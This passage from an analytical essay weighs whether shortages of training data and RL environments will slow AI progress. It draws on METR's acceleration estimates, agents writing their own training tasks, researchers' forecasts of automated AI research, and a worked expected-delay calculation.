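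*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI doing part of the research.

METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against a severe data shortage at Anthropic, but outsiders can't examine it closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included the analysis of individual bottlenecks.

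The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in a comment on the METR report, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). On an index that combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale RL. Anthropic's models began to improve faster by a similar amount only in late 2025. Each lab's progress sped up once, so Anthropic may just have benefited from large-scale RL later.

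Greenblatt's opponents had predicted that a lab would scale up RL properly and move above its old trend. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's acceleration looks rather like that. This account is partly compatible with METR's, because METR also thinks that causes other than AI assistance played a larger role in late 2025. For the months since then, there is good reason to prefer METR's account, because METR had internal data that nostalgebraist lacked.

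At OpenAI, some of the acceleration came from pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed how well 13 OpenAI models predicted unseen code. Their error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests, without claiming to be certain, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If this is correct, repairing botched training runs may have helped more than Greenblatt expected, and RL tasks had little to do with the gain from pretraining.

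RL can still matter a great deal. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from RL. But RL can improve through more compute or better methods as well as better tasks, and no lab has published how much each contributed.

A data shortage also delays progress less when the trend is faster. If the pace has doubled and each doubling of effective compute still produces the same progress, labs get eight doublings a year instead of four. A shortage that halves effective compute once would then delay progress by about six weeks, and one that halves it again every year would slow progress by an eighth.

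### When agents build their successors' tasks

Another objection to Greenblatt was that models would soon build good environments themselves. Training on these environments would improve the next model, which would then build better ones. He agreed that this loop could accelerate progress, but expected it to start gradually, with models first helping people make mediocre environments. He guessed that human engineers take a few days to build a new class of high-quality environment. He therefore thought an agent would have to succeed on at least 80% of 24-hour tasks before it could build one mostly alone, which he expected in about three years.

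By one measure, agents reached that point two years early. Naam's extrapolation of METR's trend put the length of tasks that agents complete with 80% success at nearly 27 hours in September 2026, although the labs' figures for their own work were in minutes. That month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Building an environment to a clear specification seems to be such a task.

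Labs have already started the loop. DeepSeek, for example, trained V4.1-Flash to write its own tasks. A forecaster would need to know whether the next round is faster than this one, but DeepSeek has not published that comparison.

Other labs report on AI research as a whole. According to Patel, Anthropic estimated that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing code that runs finished models. Building an environment requires both careful checking and complicated code, so neither number is a good guide to how well agents would do it. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and that overall progress will probably rise more slowly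 than its measures of research activity.

Greenblatt estimated in April, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that if AI let every employee do everything four times as fast, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Speeding up only their work on training tasks would presumably help less, since that is only part of what they do.

The loop could still prevent a shortage from getting worse, even if it never caused an explosion of progress. Suppose a lab loses half of its effective compute to bad or missing tasks this year, then, as its agents get better at writing tasks, a further quarter next year, an eighth the year after, and so on. At Greenblatt's original rate, these losses cause delays of 3, 1.2 and 0.6 months. However long this continues, the delays add up to less than five and a half months. If the loss stayed at half every year,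 the total would grow by three months each year.

A long-range forecast therefore depends less on today's shortage than on whether agents' skill at making tasks grows faster than their successors' need for harder ones. Keeping up is easiest in programming, where tests can catch many bad tasks. It is harder for tasks like planning a product launch, because an agent can invent launches but can't know which ones real customers would have liked.

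### How current forecasters weigh data

Patel's change of mind is the most interesting because he had argued that training data was scarce. Earlier this year he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he thought AI might be only months, and at most a couple of years, from matching the best human AI researchers.

Progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. Models solved famous problems without being able to ask deep questions or invent new fields, and Patel thinks those abilities matter even less in AI research. He argues that mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while labs mainly want to know whether a new training method produces a better model, which an experiment can show.

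Patel also argues that discoveries about learning tend to be useful far beyond the data that produced them. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it now also generates text and images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and these models now help in many other fields. Patel expects AI researchers of this kind to fit as much progress as between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a single year. If they do, agents won't have to wait for people to build an environment for every job.

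But Patel's own research is a reason for caution. In his experiments with Han, better data explained more of the gains in pretraining than better models did. Patel and Han warn that filtering can improve a fixed collection of text only so much. If synthetic data can't extend the collection, the main source of gains in pretraining will stall. They have no particular reason to expect this, and they mention Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could test different mixtures of data.

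Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about how far AI can advance through better research without more data from the world. Erdil co-wrote the Mechanize essays and now works at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked them about a software-only singularity, in which AI research speeds itself up enormously without more chips. Erdil's description also keeps the amount of non-synthetic data roughly fixed. He gave this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

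Erdil's best reason for doubt is that the AI systems would have to keep finding better ways to use the same chips and real-world data until they were many orders of magnitude more efficient. He thinks the evidence that they could do this is too weak. Small improvements wouldn't be enough, because each one has to help produce the next before the gains run out.

Kokotajlo replies that models' need for so much data is a problem research can solve. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that limitations such as data inefficiency will then "melt away relatively quickly". The best support for this is that people learn new jobs from far fewer examples than models do, so a more efficient way of learning must exist. But that doesn't show how soon automated researchers would find it.

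Even Erdil expects agents to improve quickly. His median date for full automation is 2040, but he predicts that by next year AI will beat any computer game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. So a forecaster can doubt that AI will stop needing real-world data and still expect labs to get enough of it for many useful skills.

In the September discussion *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three people who train models for the most likely technical reason there might be no superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described a scenario in which models become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment but remain much weaker in the real world. Labs would then need new environments for each kind of work and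 would never quite catch up. Millidge considers this unlikely because skills learned through RL already carry over to other tasks.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, was more concerned about models' poor judgement and weak ability to check their own work. Each new model fixes some weaknesses, he said, and users then run into the ones that remain. More recordings of office work wouldn't necessarily help with those.

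Millidge thinks synthetic reasoning data, added between pretraining and RL, already takes a model about 80% of the way to its final state after RL, as 张 reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. If he is right, RL tasks are less important. His view is consistent with *Qwen-CUA*, whose model had most of its ability before its last round of RL. But a model has to write the reasoning data, and that model may have gained some of its skill from earlier RL tasks, so a lab can't conclude that it needs only a fifth as many tasks.

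Schulman thinks AI could surpass the best human experts at all cognitive work done on a computer in three to four years. All three guests found it credible that AI researchers could become ten times as productive within two years. They had discussed several ways bad data or narrow environments could hold models back, but evidently did not expect these problems to delay progress by decades.

### Counting the shortage only once

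Some estimates of how AI research might accelerate don't treat data as a separate input. Whitfill and Wu's estimate used compute and researchers' labour. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers how the benefits of better algorithms change as training compute grows. In his invented example, a new model design improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and fourfold in one with 100,000 times as much compute. Better data may show the opposite pattern, since Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps large models less than small ones.

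A forecasting model without a separate term for data can still include the effects of data. If better tasks let a lab train an equally good agent with half the compute, a forecaster who measures only ability and compute will record a twofold gain in efficiency. Past efficiency gains therefore already reflect both the data that labs acquired and the progress they lost because they couldn't get more. Extending the past trend and then subtracting for the whole data shortage would count part of the shortage twice, so the right adjustment covers only the amount by which the shortage gets worse.

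Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the shortage gets no worse, a 35% chance that it wastes an extra half of effective compute once, and a 15% chance that it wastes a further half every year. For a skill that the trend would reach in three years, the delays at Greenblatt's original rate are zero, 3 months and 12 months:

expected delay = 0.50 × 0 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.15 × 12 = 2.85 months

These probabilities are only an example, but more than 60% of the expected delay comes from the least likely case. A forecaster would learn most from evidence about that case, such as whether tasks of equal difficulty are becoming more expensive and whether labs are waiting longer for them.
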